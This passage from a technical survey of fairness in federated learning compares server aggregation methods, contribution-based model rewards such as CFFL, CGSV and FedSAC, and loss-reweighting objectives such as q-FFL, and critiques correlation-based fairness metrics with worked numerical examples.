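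In *Rethinking Fair Federated Learning from Parameter and Client View*, Guan, Huang and colleagues (2025) propose FedPW, which also discards parameter changes it treats as redundant and scales up the rest. They argue that protecting weak clients throughout training hinders the global model and can leave it both less fair and less accurate. FedPW instead adapts the client weights to the phase of training, using the direction of the clients' updates and the variation in their performance.

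A server can also keep every change and give each parameter its own weight. Chang, He and Hao (2026), in *Fisher-Informed Parameterwise Aggregation for Federated Learning with Heterogeneous Data*, do this with the Fisher information matrix, which measures how strongly a client's data pin down each parameter or combination of parameters. If we ignore the combinations, client $k$'s weight for parameter $i$ is

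$$\frac{n_k h_{k,i}}{\sum_j n_j h_{j,i}},$$

where $n_k$ is its number of examples and $h_{k,i}$ is the sensitivity of its model to that parameter. Suppose that the sensitivity to parameter 3 is 0.9 for B and 0.1 for A in the earlier example. B's weight for that parameter then rises from 0.20 to 0.69, and the combined change becomes 0.54 instead of −0.2. The full method, FIPA, does include the combinations, but keeps only the few strongest for each client to save computing and communication.

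### Correcting the direction of the combined update

Other methods look for conflict between whole updates or whole layers. Wang, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *Federated Learning with Fair Averaging*, propose FedFV, which treats two updates as conflicting if their cosine similarity is negative. It then removes the conflicting part of each by projection:

$$\Delta_k \leftarrow \Delta_k - \frac{\Delta_k \cdot \Delta_j}{\lVert \Delta_j \rVert^2}\,\Delta_j$$

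Suppose A sends (1, 0) and B sends (−0.6, 0.8), again with weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The similarity is −0.6. The weighted average is (0.68, 0.16), which moves against B's update. Projection turns A's update into (0.64, 0.48), at right angles to B's original update, and turns B's into (0, 0.8). With the same weights, the combined update is (0.51, 0.54), which makes some progress for both clients. The updates (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the three-client example are already at right angles, so FedFV would not change them, however little weight the third client had.

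Two updates can also agree overall and still conflict in one part of the network. If two clients both send (3, 0) for the early layers but send 1 and −1 for the last layer, the cosine similarity of their whole updates is 0.8, so a check on whole updates would miss the conflict in the last layer. FedLF works layer by layer for that reason. As Mukhtiar and colleagues describe it, the server finds a fair direction for each layer separately and then joins these into one update, so that no single client dominates. The layer-wise approach fits the earlier finding by Elhussein, Pollet and Gürsoy that clients' networks diverge most in the later layers. *FedAWA* includes a layer-wise version too, and *A Federated Deepfake Speech Detection Method Based on Layer-Wise Center-Guided Weighting Aggregation* (2026) sets weights for each layer by comparing the clients' models with a central reference.

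### FedPCD and whom its priority protects

The name of Irshaid, Varam and AlHajri (2026), in *FedPCD*, could suggest a scheme for favouring important contributors, since it stands for priority-constrained descent in a federated setting. The priority actually belongs to the combined update of federated averaging, and every client gets the same minimum guarantee. The server looks for the direction $d$ closest to that combined update which still makes a minimum amount of progress for each client:

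$$\min_d \; \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert d - g_0 \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad g_k \cdot d \ge \tau \;\text{ for every client } k$$

Here $g_0$ is the combined update and $g_k$ is client $k$'s update, both scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ sets the minimum progress. If the combined update meets every condition, the server leaves it unchanged. Otherwise it adds just enough of the neglected clients' updates to meet the conditions and then restores the original length.

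The next table applies this to A and B with $\tau = 0.1$ and compares it with FedFV's projection step. Progress is the length of the combined update in the direction of the client's own update.

| Method | Combined update | Progress for A | Progress for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted average | (0.68, 0.16) | 0.68 | −0.28 |
| FedFV, projection only | (0.51, 0.54) | 0.51 | 0.13 |
| FedPCD | (0.51, 0.48) | 0.51 | 0.08 |

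FedPCD thus protects any client that averaging would neglect, regardless of what that client contributes. Large clients still have more influence on $g_0$, which uses the ordinary weights. But the conditions do not reward clients for their contributions, and a client with faulty data gets the same guarantee as any other.

The guarantee covers only the step's direction, so a client's loss can still rise if the step is too long. Irshaid and colleagues also don't guarantee the client's accuracy. If two clients send exactly opposite updates, no direction can satisfy both.

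In most device networks, only a few clients take part in each round, so the server has conditions for only those few. FedPCD therefore also keeps the latest update from every client seen in the previous ten rounds. If 10 of 100 clients take part in each round, this raises the expected number of clients with a condition from 10 to about 69.

Irshaid and colleagues compared FedPCD with ten other methods on three image datasets. They used 100 clients, repeated each run with five random seeds, and varied how unevenly they divided the image categories among the clients. The table gives results for the most uneven division, with a tenth of the clients taking part in each round. "Worst tenth" is the average accuracy of the ten clients with the lowest accuracy, and the FedPCD row gives results from its best setting for each dataset.

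| Method | CIFAR-10: standard deviation | CIFAR-10: worst tenth (%) | Fashion-MNIST: worst tenth (%) | CIFAR-100: worst tenth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 15.9 | 29.9 | 30.5 | 0.8 |
| FedHEAL | 16.2 | 29.0 | 30.0 | 0.8 |
| FedPW | 16.9 | 25.4 | 45.6 | 0.9 |
| FedFV | 11.0 | 50.2 | 53.5 | 3.7 |
| FedLF | 8.9 | 56.9 | 65.7 | 1.1 |
| FedPCD | 8.9 | 58.0 | 63.2 | 7.3 |

FedPCD had the highest average accuracy in all 18 combinations of dataset, participation rate and unevenness. It also had the best result for the worst tenth of clients in 17 of them, and FedLF had the best in the other, on Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-100, FedPCD had a higher standard deviation than the other methods, which Irshaid and colleagues attribute to its higher average.

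FedHEAL and FedPW, the two methods that select individual parameters, did no better than federated averaging on CIFAR-10. The test may not have suited FedHEAL, which was designed for clients whose images look different but cover the same mix of categories. Here the mix differed between clients. FedHEAL also needs a record of each client's past changes, which builds up slowly when a client takes part in one round out of ten.

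Irshaid and colleagues then removed parts of FedPCD one at a time, on CIFAR-10 with the same uneven division.

| Version | Average accuracy (%) | Standard deviation | Worst tenth (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 57.5 | 15.9 | 29.9 |
| Complete FedPCD | 74.8 | 8.9 | 58.0 |
| No memory of absent clients | 59.3 | 16.2 | 29.7 |
| Minimum progress set to zero | 74.3 | 9.2 | 57.6 |
| No scaling of updates to length 1 | 73.0 | 9.4 | 54.4 |
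| No priority for the combined update | 70.8 | 12.1 | 46.9 |

Almost all of the gain disappears without the memory, so much of the gap under federated averaging seems to come from clients that are absent in a given round and have no weight in it. FedFV and FedLF, which also did well, had the same ten-round memory in this comparison. Setting the minimum progress to zero makes little difference, but it doesn't remove the protection, because it still forbids any move against a client's stored update.

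Irshaid and colleagues tested FedPCD only at participation rates of 5 and 10 per cent. It's hard to know how much it would help a group of hospitals that all take part in every round, because no clients would be absent. The server also has to see each client's update separately, which rules out secure aggregation.

### Does the single weight cause the gap?

None of these experiments compares the gaps produced by raising a contributor's weight on its whole update with the gaps produced by raising it only on the parameters that matter to that contributor. So the claim that full-update weighting makes contribution bonuses more harmful is an inference from the arithmetic and related tests.

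The closest test is in FedHEAL, which evaluates its two parts separately. Using the filter alone changes only how individual parameters are treated and keeps the client weights from federated averaging. The Office-Caltech dataset contains pictures of objects from four sources, with five clients for each source.

| Accuracy on Office-Caltech (%) | Amazon | DSLR | Caltech | Webcam | Average | Standard deviation |
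|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 72.63 | 56.67 | 58.57 | 45.52 | 58.35 | 11.13 |
| Parameter filter only | 68.42 | 66.00 | 57.95 | 66.55 | 64.73 | 4.64 |
| New client weights only | 66.73 | 63.33 | 57.59 | 53.10 | 60.19 | 6.05 |
| Both | 67.90 | 66.00 | 59.28 | 66.21 | 64.85 | 3.80 |

The filter alone cut the standard deviation by more than half. Webcam gained 21 points, and Amazon, the best-served source, lost about four. This is good evidence that treating all parameters alike was part of the problem on this collection. On Digits, the filter reduced the standard deviation only from 23.82 to 23.32. Each result comes from a single fixed random seed. The weights in these runs depended on data size, with no bonus for contribution.

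The version with new client weights applies one weight to each whole update and still narrows the gap considerably. On Digits, it reduced the standard deviation to 22.64, a larger reduction than the filter achieved. Weighting whole updates can therefore help the clients that are behind if it gives them more weight.

Chang and colleagues isolated the effect of the server's averaging better. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 with federated averaging for 1,000 rounds, then continued for 15 more with either federated averaging or FIPA. When categories were divided most unevenly among clients, a network with 23,000 parameters reached a best accuracy in those 15 rounds of 51.1 per cent with federated averaging and 60.7 per cent with FIPA. With the least uneven division, the figures were 67.0 and 69.3 per cent. Chang and colleagues argue that a single weight per client can amplify drift where the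 clients' updates disagree, and FIPA's larger gain under the more uneven division fits that explanation. But they report only overall accuracy, so the experiment doesn't show whether accuracy improved for the clients that were behind.

*CoRe-Fed* comes closest to testing a contribution-based weight on its own. When the weights were used without the other half of the method, fairness improved only marginally and accuracy fell. The paper measures fairness by the distances between the clients' models and the global model, which reflect divergence more directly than they reflect the accuracy gap.

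## What happens when high contributors are given better models?

Model rewards deliberately create a gap between the models of high and low contributors. Methods differ in how they weaken a low contributor's model and in how much of a client's own training its model retains. The second difference matters because a client's own training can produce a high fairness score without any reward.

### Sending low contributors fewer changes

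*Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning* introduced one of the earliest of these methods, CFFL. Each round has five steps:

1. Every client trains on its own data and uploads its update, or only the tenth of its changes that are largest.
2. The server adds each client's update to a model and measures the accuracy on a validation set.
3. It turns these accuracies into reputations, using a steep function that exaggerates differences. With two clients, accuracies in the ratio 60 to 40 give new reputations in the ratio 2.8 to 1. The server then averages the new reputation with the old one.
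4. It expels any client whose reputation falls below a third of the average.
5. It sends each remaining client part of the combined update, starting with the largest changes. A client with half the top reputation and half as much data as the largest client receives a quarter of the changes.

If clients' data cover different numbers of categories, the server uses the number of categories instead of the amount of data, and expels only clients that fall below a sixth of the average.

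RFFL, from *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need*, needs no validation set because it bases reputations on alignment. The client then changes its model $w_i$ as follows:

$$w_i \leftarrow w_i + \Delta_i + \bigl(\mathrm{top}_{q_i}(\Delta) - r_i\Delta_i\bigr)$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the client's own update, $\Delta$ is the combined update, $\mathrm{top}_{q_i}$ keeps the $q_i$ largest changes and sets the rest to zero, and $r_i$ is the client's reputation. The subtraction avoids counting the client's own share twice. Reputations sum to one, so each of ten similar clients still keeps about 90 per cent of its own update on top of the reward. CFFL's clients keep their own updates in much the same way.

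Xu, Lyu and colleagues, in *Gradient-Driven Rewards to Guarantee Fairness in Collaborative Machine Learning* (2021), also use alignment in their method, CGSV. But a client in CGSV adds only the reward to its model:

$$q_i = D\,\frac{\tanh(\beta r_i)}{\max_j \tanh(\beta r_j)}, \qquad w_i \leftarrow w_i + \mathrm{top}_{q_i}(\Delta)$$

$D$ is the number of parameters, and $\beta$ controls how much the server rewards low contributors. To illustrate the method, Xu and colleagues gave each of five clients 600 images of handwritten digits from MNIST and corrupted some of the labels.

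| Client | Corrupted labels (%) | Average alignment | Changes withheld (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 0.194 | 34.9 |
| 2 | 40 | 0.088 | 67.6 |
| 3 | 60 | 0.043 | 83.0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.331 | 3.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.342 | 1.1 |

The worse a client's labels were, the further its final model was from the server's.

An infinite $\beta$ would give everyone the full update, but Xu and colleagues tested values only from 1 to 2. In that range, $\beta$ has little effect. With the average alignments above as reputations, client 3 would receive 13 per cent of the changes at $\beta = 1$ and 14 per cent at $\beta = 2$. Its share would reach 41 per cent only at a $\beta$ of about 10. In the main experiments, raising $\beta$ from 1 to 2 never changed the clients' average accuracy by more than two points.

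### Blending, pruning and narrowing the model

*Redefining Contributions* (2024) proposes ShapFed, which scores clients separately for each category. The last layer of a classifier has its own set of parameters for every category, so the server can measure alignment on each set. A hospital with hardly any pneumonia cases might score low for pneumonia and high for everything else. Client $i$ then starts the next round from a blend of the global model $w$ and its own latest model:

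$$\bar{w}_i = \gamma_i w + (1-\gamma_i)\,w_i$$

The share $\gamma_i$ rises with the client's contribution, so a client at 0.9 gets something close to the global model, while one at 0.3 mostly continues with its own. ShapFed also uses the contribution scores as aggregation weights, which outperformed federated averaging in tests on CIFAR-10, chest X-rays and skin images, particularly when clients had uneven mixes of categories.

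FedSAC removes neurons, the small computing units that make up a network. To score a neuron's importance, the server sets all of its parameters to zero and measures how much the loss on a validation set rises. The server scales these scores to add up to 100, then fills each client's submodel with neurons, starting with the least important, until their total importance matches the client's reputation. Suppose a network has five neurons with importance 5, 10, 15, 30 and 40. A client with a reputation of 30 gets the three least important neurons, which are more than half the network. A client with a reputation of 60 gets four, and the top contributor gets all five.

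Filling the submodel in this order keeps most neurons in training. The server averages each parameter over the clients that had it, so a neuron that few clients received still gets full weight. The gap between clients depends on $\beta$ in the reputation formula, $r_i \propto e^{\beta c_i}$, where $c_i$ is standalone accuracy. If two clients reach 35 and 40 per cent accuracy alone, the weaker one's reputation is 61 per cent of the other's at $\beta = 10$ but only 29 per cent at $\beta = 25$. *FedSAC* used $\beta$ values across that range.

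*Aequa* (Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar, 2025) trains a single "slimmable" network that still works when the server cuts it to a fraction of its width. At each training step, a client updates the full network and a narrower version of random width. The server averages all clients' models equally. It assigns widths only after training, giving wider versions to higher contributors.

Every client handles the full model during training, so a low contributor could copy it. Tastan and colleagues therefore require each client to train inside a trusted execution environment, a sealed part of its hardware that hides the model from the client. They also object to earlier schemes that send participants partial updates, because low contributors can still receive high-quality updates from high contributors, and because clients start each round from different models, which may make training unstable.

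Aequa's allocation rule starts from the clients' contributions, such as their standalone accuracies. It requires the narrowest version of the network to be weak enough that the lowest contributor improves no more than the highest. In the earlier example, clients A, B and C reach 55, 65 and 75 per cent alone. If the full network reaches 88 per cent, C gains 13 points, so the narrowest version may reach at most 68. The server could then give all three clients the same 13-point gain, with final accuracies of 68, 78 and 88. The gap between A and C would stay at 20 points.

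| Method | What a low contributor receives | Do contribution scores set the aggregation weights? | Does the client keep its own training? |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFFL | Only the largest changes | No | Yes |
| RFFL | Only the largest changes | Yes | Yes |
| CGSV | Only the largest changes | Yes | No |
| ShapFed | A blend with more of its own model | Yes | Yes |
| FedSAC | A submodel without the most important neurons | No | No |
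| Aequa | A narrower network | No | No |

Other schemes vary how often a client receives the latest model.

### The case for unequal models

The designers' main argument is that competitors have little reason to contribute their best data if everyone gets the same model. Giving low contributors a weaker model partly solves this problem, and it need not harm them if that model is still better than one they could train alone.

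The experiments support the narrower claim that these methods can catch crude free riders. In one CFFL test, a client that uploaded random numbers was removed early in training. RFFL expelled such clients within five rounds. But random updates are easy to spot because they rarely point in the same direction as a real update. A free rider that uses the common trick of sending back an old combined update might get a good alignment score if successive updates point in similar directions.

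When clients with deliberately mislabelled data outnumbered honest ones, RFFL often expelled the honest clients, which then had to train alone. *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need* acknowledges that such attackers are hard to tell from honest clients with small or poor datasets.

The CFFL, RFFL, CGSV and FedSAC experiments did not test whether the promise of a better model leads clients to contribute more, because each client's data was fixed in advance.

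### How large the gap is

Xu and colleagues tested CGSV on images and text, with five or ten clients. In some tests the clients had different amounts of data, and in others they had equal amounts but different numbers of categories. The published tables give the clients' average and highest accuracy, which is enough to calculate the best client's lead over the average of the others. Rounding makes these leads uncertain by about a point. "Fairness score" is the correlation between standalone and final accuracy. The results are for $\beta = 1$.

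| Task and difference between clients | Alone: average (highest) | CGSV: average (highest) | Best client's lead, alone | Best client's lead, CGSV | Fairness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, amount of data | 88 (92) | 94 (95) | 4 | 1 | 0.96 |
| MNIST, categories | 53 (92) | 74 (95) | 43 | 23 | 0.95 |
| CIFAR-10, amount of data | 43 (49) | 60 (62) | 7 | 2 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10, categories | 31 (44) | 35 (54) | 14 | 21 | 1.00 |
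| Film reviews, amount of data | 47 (56) | 62 (76) | 11 | 18 | 0.96 |
| Stanford sentiment, amount of data | 31 (34) | 35 (36) | 4 | 1 | 0.98 |

The best client's lead varied greatly across the six settings. In four of them it was smaller than without collaboration, and in three of those four it was only one or two points. Average accuracy rose in all six, which supports the claim that clients can gain from an unequal scheme but doesn't show that every client did.

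All these accuracies are measured on a shared test set. A client that has images of only one digit and trains alone scores about 10 per cent, because its model always predicts that digit. The same model would be almost perfect on the client's own data. The large gains in the categories tests are therefore useful only to clients that need to recognise digits missing from their own data. Xu and colleagues assume that all clients share one learning objective and so have this need.

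A low contributor would also want to know how much better the ordinary global model would have been, but the published baseline doesn't show this. For MNIST with different categories, Xu and colleagues report an average accuracy of 53% and a highest accuracy of 93% under federated averaging. If everyone had the same model, these figures would be equal on a shared test set. They probably differ because of extra local training at the end, which *FedSAC* describes as the usual way to make a correlation computable for federated averaging. CGSV's 21-point advantage in average accuracy is therefore not an advantage over the plain global model.

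Results conflict on whether CFFL gives clients better models than they could train alone. *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning* reports that every participant beat its standalone model. *A Reputation Mechanism Is All You Need* tested CFFL with different networks in 11 settings, and the clients' average accuracy was below the standalone average in nine and equal to it in two. With ten clients and different categories of MNIST digits, average accuracy was 53 per cent for standalone training and 34 per cent for CFFL, and the highest accuracy was 92 and 44 per cent respectively, yet CFFL's fairness score was still 0.81. In the retinal experiment, CFFL and CGSV also left the outlying client far below its standalone score, though CFFL did no worse there than plain averaging.

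### What the top contributor pays

Even a high contributor can get a worse model under a model-reward scheme than under federated averaging. In the original CFFL experiments, this happened to the client with the best model in all six settings. On MNIST with 20 clients, that client reached 93.3 per cent accuracy, compared with 96.3 under federated averaging and 90.6 when training alone, so CFFL gave it less than half the improvement that federated averaging did.

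*FedSAC* attributes such losses to inconsistent local models. When clients receive different changes, their models diverge, and an update that suits one may not suit another. Submodels partly avoid this problem because they are all parts of the same network. The next table shows the highest accuracy and the fairness score on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, averaged over five runs. In the "mixed" test, clients differed in both the amount of data and the mix of categories.

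| Method | Amount of data: highest accuracy (%) | Score | Categories: highest accuracy (%) | Score | Mixed: highest accuracy (%) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each client alone | 41.2 | – | 37.5 | – | 33.8 | – |
| Federated averaging | 48.4 | 0.15 | 42.6 | 0.85 | 48.8 | 0.11 |
| CFFL | 47.9 | 0.94 | 42.1 | 0.90 | 44.4 | 0.30 |
| CGSV | 34.6 | 0.91 | 39.3 | 0.91 | 47.2 | 0.63 |
| FedSAC | 48.6 | 0.99 | 44.2 | 0.99 | 49.1 | 0.99 |

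When clients had different amounts of data, CGSV scored 0.91 for fairness even though its best client was 6.6 points behind the best standalone model. FedSAC's best client beat the best client under federated averaging by 0.1 to 2.3 points in all 15 settings, which included two other image collections. Giving some clients weaker models therefore doesn't have to make the top contributor's model worse.

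FedSAC's fairness depends heavily on its importance scores. In the mixed test, treating all neurons as equally important reduced the fairness score from 0.99 to 0.11.

These tables don't show how far behind the other clients were. If FedSAC keeps within its own upper limit on rewards, a client that reaches 30 per cent accuracy training alone must stay below 39.3 per cent when the top client has 48.6 per cent. Every method in the comparison used the clients' standalone accuracies as their contributions, and its results were then scored by their correlation with those same accuracies. The comparison therefore tests whether rewards follow known contributions, but not whether a server could estimate those contributions.

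Xu et al. and *FedSAC* both prove that, under certain conditions, a client with a higher score gets a model with a lower loss. Both proofs assume that the loss curves upwards by at least $\mu$ and at most $L$ in every direction, with $L \le \mu$. Since $L$ can't be less than $\mu$, the two must be equal. The loss must then be shaped like a perfectly round bowl, where a model's loss depends only on its distance from the lowest point. Neural networks don't have losses of this shape, so the guarantees don't cover the networks in the experiments.

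### Why a correlation doesn't measure the gap

*FedSAC* gives an example with three clients that contribute 1, 9 and 11 and receive rewards of 99, 99.2 and 99.3. The Pearson correlation between contributions and rewards is 0.99, although the client that contributed least is only 0.3 points behind the top one. If the rewards were 60, 80 and 90, that client would be 30 points behind, but the correlation would still be 0.99. The differences between rewards would be 100 times as large, but so would the overall spread that Pearson's formula divides them by, so the factor of 100 cancels out.

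The same property can make the score very unstable when models are almost equally good. In an MNIST test with five clients, Xu and colleagues found an average accuracy of 96 per cent and a highest accuracy of 97 per cent at all four values of $\beta$, but the fairness score was above 0.99 at the first three values and −0.34 at the last. *Collaborative Fairness in Federated Learning* reports a similar result for DSSGD, an older method without contribution-based rewards. With ten clients on MNIST, DSSGD scored −0.78 when clients uploaded a tenth of their changes and 0.91 when they uploaded all of them.

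*Re-examining Contribution Fairness in Federated Learning* (Costa Campos, 2026), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo, tests CFFL and ACGSV, apparently a version of CGSV, on four datasets with several ways of dividing the data. In these tests, Pearson's coefficient could stay high even when most clients had nearly identical final accuracy and were ranked in the wrong order.

One weak client is enough to produce a high correlation between standalone and final accuracy. Suppose four clients have standalone accuracies of 30, 70, 72 and 74 per cent and final accuracies of 60, 80.3, 80.2 and 80.1 per cent. The three strongest clients finish with almost equal accuracies, in the reverse of their standalone order. The correlation is still 0.996, because the weak client is far below the others on both measures.

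Costa Campos proposes two measures in place of the single score. Kendall's tau compares the order of clients by contribution with their order by final accuracy, and the Gini mean difference is the average gap between pairs of clients:

$$\tau = \frac{P - Q}{K(K-1)/2}, \qquad G = \frac{\sum_{i<j}|a_i - a_j|}{K(K-1)/2}$$

Here $K$ is the number of clients, $a_i$ is a client's final accuracy, $P$ is the number of pairs in the same order on both lists, and $Q$ is the number in opposite order. The denominator is the total number of pairs. In the four-client example, three pairs agree and three disagree, so $\tau$ is 0. Clients A, B and C give the following results:

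| Final accuracy of A, B and C (%) | Pearson's coefficient | Kendall's tau | Gini mean difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64, 76, 88 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 16.0 |
| 75, 76, 77 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 77, 75, 76 | −0.5 | −0.3 | 1.3 |

Unlike Pearson's coefficient, the mean difference distinguishes the first two outcomes. It also measures the performance gap, so a value that counts as success for contribution fairness counts as failure for cross-client fairness.

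Both measures have weaknesses. A reversal of 0.1 points lowers $\tau$ as much as one of 20, so noise can change $\tau$ a lot when clients are nearly level. A single client can determine the mean difference, which is 10.2 points in the four-client example entirely because of the weak client. Neither measure shows whether any client gained from joining. If A, B and C ended with 40, 50 and 60 per cent, $\tau$ would be 1 and the mean difference 13.3, but all three would have done better alone.

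### What actually separates the models

Costa Campos also varied parts of the two methods one at a time to find which parts produced the differences between clients. Withholding changes made clients' models differ mainly when the server withheld at least 70 per cent of them. Below that, clients tended to end up with nearly the same accuracy.

This fits the technique's original purpose, which was to compress updates without harming training. Such compression works because a few large changes often account for most of an update. For example, suppose an update consists of ten changes, one each of sizes 10, 6, 4 and 2 and six of size 1. A client that receives only the three largest changes gets an update with a cosine similarity of 0.97 to the full one. If it receives only the largest, the similarity falls to 0.79.

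By this standard, many low contributors would hardly notice the penalty. In Xu and colleagues' example with corrupted labels, only the client with 60 per cent wrong labels was above the 70 per cent level, and the client with 40 per cent was just below it.

If the same level applies to RFFL, it would have little room for such strong penalties, because only a narrow range of reputations lies between almost no penalty and expulsion. With ten clients and a top reputation of 0.15, a client loses 70 per cent of the changes only if its reputation is below 0.045, and the server expels it below 0.033.

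Much of the separation that Costa Campos observed came instead from clients keeping their own local updates. RFFL's formula shows why this can raise the fairness score. If the server sent no reward, each client would keep training alone and end up with roughly its standalone model. The correlation between final and standalone accuracies would then be close to 1, so a federation in which nobody shared anything could get a nearly perfect score.

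The federated averaging baseline in *FedSAC* supports the same conclusion. Every client received the same model and then trained it for one more pass over its own data. When clients had different categories, this extra pass alone produced fairness scores of 0.85, 0.71 and 0.78 on three image collections. When they had different amounts of data, the scores were only 0.15, −0.19 and −0.20, so the effect depends on how the clients differ. An extra pass over a single category probably changes a model much more than an extra pass over a small but balanced dataset.

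ShapFed may be open to the same problem, since its low contributors keep most of their own model. Clients don't add their own updates in CGSV as Xu and colleagues describe it, so the problem would arise only in versions where they do.

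## What does equalising performance cost, and who pays?

Model rewards create a performance gap between clients on purpose, while methods for cross-client fairness are designed to close such gaps. Most do this by giving more weight to the clients that the global model serves worst. Because all clients share one model, improving it for these clients often makes it worse for others. Equalising performance can also weaken clients' incentives to collect good data or take part.

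### Protecting the worst-served client

Federated averaging assumes that the people who will use a model resemble the people whose data trained it. *Agnostic Federated Learning* (Mohri, Sivek and Suresh, 2019) gives an example in which this assumption fails. A developer's training data comes mainly from expensive phones, and 70 per cent of the people who use those phones are software engineers or other technical people. The share is 5 per cent on other phones, which most people own. A model trained on the pooled data would suit users of expensive phones rather than the wider population.

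Agnostic federated learning therefore prepares for the least favourable mix of clients:

$$\min_w \; \max_{\lambda \in \Lambda} \; \sum_k \lambda_k F_k(w)$$

Here $F_k(w)$ is the model's loss on client $k$'s data, $\lambda_k$ is that client's share of the mix, and $\Lambda$ is the set of mixes that the designers consider possible. If every mix is possible, the worst one consists entirely of data from the client with the highest loss, because a weighted average can't exceed its largest term. Mohri and colleagues call the resulting property good-intent fairness. For very large networks, they recommend protecting clusters of clients instead of individual clients.

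They also show that this goal and the usual one can lead to different models even with unlimited data. In their example, two clients' inputs are all identical, so the model must give every input the same probability of label 1. The predictable client's correct label is always 1, while the unpredictable client's is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The model's loss on an example is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct label.

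Minimising the average loss gives label 1 a probability of 0.75. The predictable client's loss is then 0.29 and the unpredictable client's is 0.84. Agnostic federated learning gives label 1 a probability of 0.5, which makes both losses 0.69. This lowers the unpredictable client's loss by 0.14 but raises the predictable client's by 0.41.

### Raising each loss to a power

Li and colleagues wanted a less rigid method, with a setting for how strongly to favour badly served clients. Their objective, q-FFL, raises each client's loss to the power $q+1$:

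$$\min_w \; \sum_k \frac{p_k}{q+1}\, F_k(w)^{q+1}$$

$p_k$ is the client's ordinary weight, usually its share of the data. Differentiating gives $\sum_k p_k F_k^q \nabla F_k$, where $\nabla F_k$ is the gradient, the direction in which the client's loss rises fastest, so the client's effective weight is $p_k F_k^q$. Suppose a large client has 80 per cent of the data and a loss of 0.5, while a small one has 20 per cent and a loss of 1.

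| $q$ | Large client, $p_k F_k^q$ | Small client, $p_k F_k^q$ | Large client's share of the weight | Small client's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 80% | 20% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 67% | 33% |
| 5 | 0.025 | 0.2 | 11% | 89% |

At $q = 0$ the method is the same as ordinary training, and at very high values it approaches agnostic federated learning. During training, the small client's extra weight shrinks as its loss falls. Changing $q$ also changes the overall size of each step. The training algorithm, q-FedAvg, corrects for this so designers don't have to retune the step size for every value.

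In the original experiments, q-FFL reduced the variance of accuracy across devices by 45 per cent on average, with little change in mean accuracy. The table compares $q = 0$ with the value of $q$ that Li and colleagues chose for each dataset.

| Dataset | Chosen $q$ | Average accuracy (%) | Worst tenth of devices (%) | Best tenth (%) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic data | 1 | 80.8 → 79.0 | 18.8 → 31.1 | 100 → 100 | 724 → 472 |
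| Vehicle sensors | 5 | 87.3 → 87.7 | 43.0 → 69.9 | 95.7 → 94.0 | 291 → 48 |
| Sentiment of tweets | 1 | 65.1 → 66.5 | 15.9 → 23.0 | 100 → 100 | 697 → 509 |
| Shakespeare text | 0.001 | 51.1 → 52.1 | 39.7 → 42.1 | 72.9 → 69.0 | 82 → 54 |

The chosen values range from 0.001 to 5, so a value that works for one task is a poor guide to what will work for another. Li and colleagues suggest training several models with different values and comparing them on validation data.

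In a smaller test, three clients each held images of one type of clothing. With the higher of two positive values of $q$, accuracy on shirts rose from 66.0 to 74.7 per cent, compared with 71.4 per cent for agnostic federated learning. Accuracy fell from 84.5 to 77.9 per cent on pullovers and from 85.9 to 78.7 per cent on T-shirts. Average accuracy fell by 1.7 points.

Later tests have been less favourable to q-FFL. On the retinal photographs, for example, it did little for the outlying client. Behfar and Mortier (2026) point out in *Cumulative Utility Parity for Fair Federated Learning under Intermittent Client Participation* that the method also assumes clients have similar opportunities to take part. In a record of 1,000 real mobile devices, 213 were charging and on Wi-Fi less than 5 per cent of the time, and over 60 per cent were available less than half the time. Giving a phone a high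 weight has no effect in rounds it misses. Behfar and Mortier propose dividing the total fall in each client's loss over all rounds by the client's availability, then making these figures more equal.

### Penalising disagreement between updates

Another approach adds a penalty to the average loss. Kharaghani, Dadras and Löfstedt (2025), in *Fairness Regularization in Federated Learning*, compare a penalty on differences between clients' losses, FairLoss, with one on differences between their gradients, FairGrad:

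$$\min_w \; F(w) + \frac{\gamma}{2K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert \nabla F_k(w) - \nabla F(w) \rVert^2$$

Here $F$ is the plain average of the clients' losses and $\gamma$ sets the strength of the penalty. The reasoning differs from that of q-FFL. When training settles, the average gradient is zero. If the penalty is also zero, every client's own gradient must be zero, so no small change to the model would help any of them, although their losses can still differ.

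FairGrad compares each client's gradient with the average from the previous round. A more exact version, FairGrad*, uses the current average but needs an extra exchange with the server. Both require second derivatives, which take a lot of computation. The next table shows results for the middle of three levels of heterogeneity, with 50 clients on CIFAR-10 and 100 on the other two image datasets. Only the relative size of the variances matters here.

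| Method | CIFAR-10: accuracy (%) | Variance | CIFAR-100: accuracy (%) | Variance | Tiny ImageNet: accuracy (%) | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federated averaging | 84.9 | 1.50 | 66.7 | 0.96 | 59.4 | 0.53 |
| q-FFL | 84.6 | 1.52 | 67.7 | 0.86 | 59.3 | 0.56 |
| FairLoss | 84.7 | 1.51 | 67.6 | 0.88 | 59.6 | 0.53 |
| FairGrad | 86.7 | 1.11 | 69.4 | 0.91 | 62.2 | 0.56 |
| FairGrad* | 84.8 | 1.55 | 70.8 | 0.77 | 63.5 | 0.56 |

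Across all nine combinations of these datasets and levels of heterogeneity, FairGrad had higher accuracy than federated averaging, and in six it also had lower variance. More even performance therefore doesn't always mean lower accuracy. But FairGrad*, which follows the intended penalty more closely than FairGrad, did no better than federated averaging on CIFAR-10, so the penalty alone may not explain FairGrad's gains. q-FFL had lower variance than federated averaging in only three of the nine combinations. On MNIST, an easier task with ten clients, the methods barely differed.

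### When a high loss can't be reduced

A client may have a high loss because its data is noisy or its task is hard, rather than because the model neglects it. Erraji, Perrot and Bellet (2026), in *Loss Gap Parity for Fairness in Heterogeneous Federated Learning*, point out that if all clients have the same loss, it can't be lower than the best loss achievable for the client with the hardest data, so clients with easier data have to do worse than they could.

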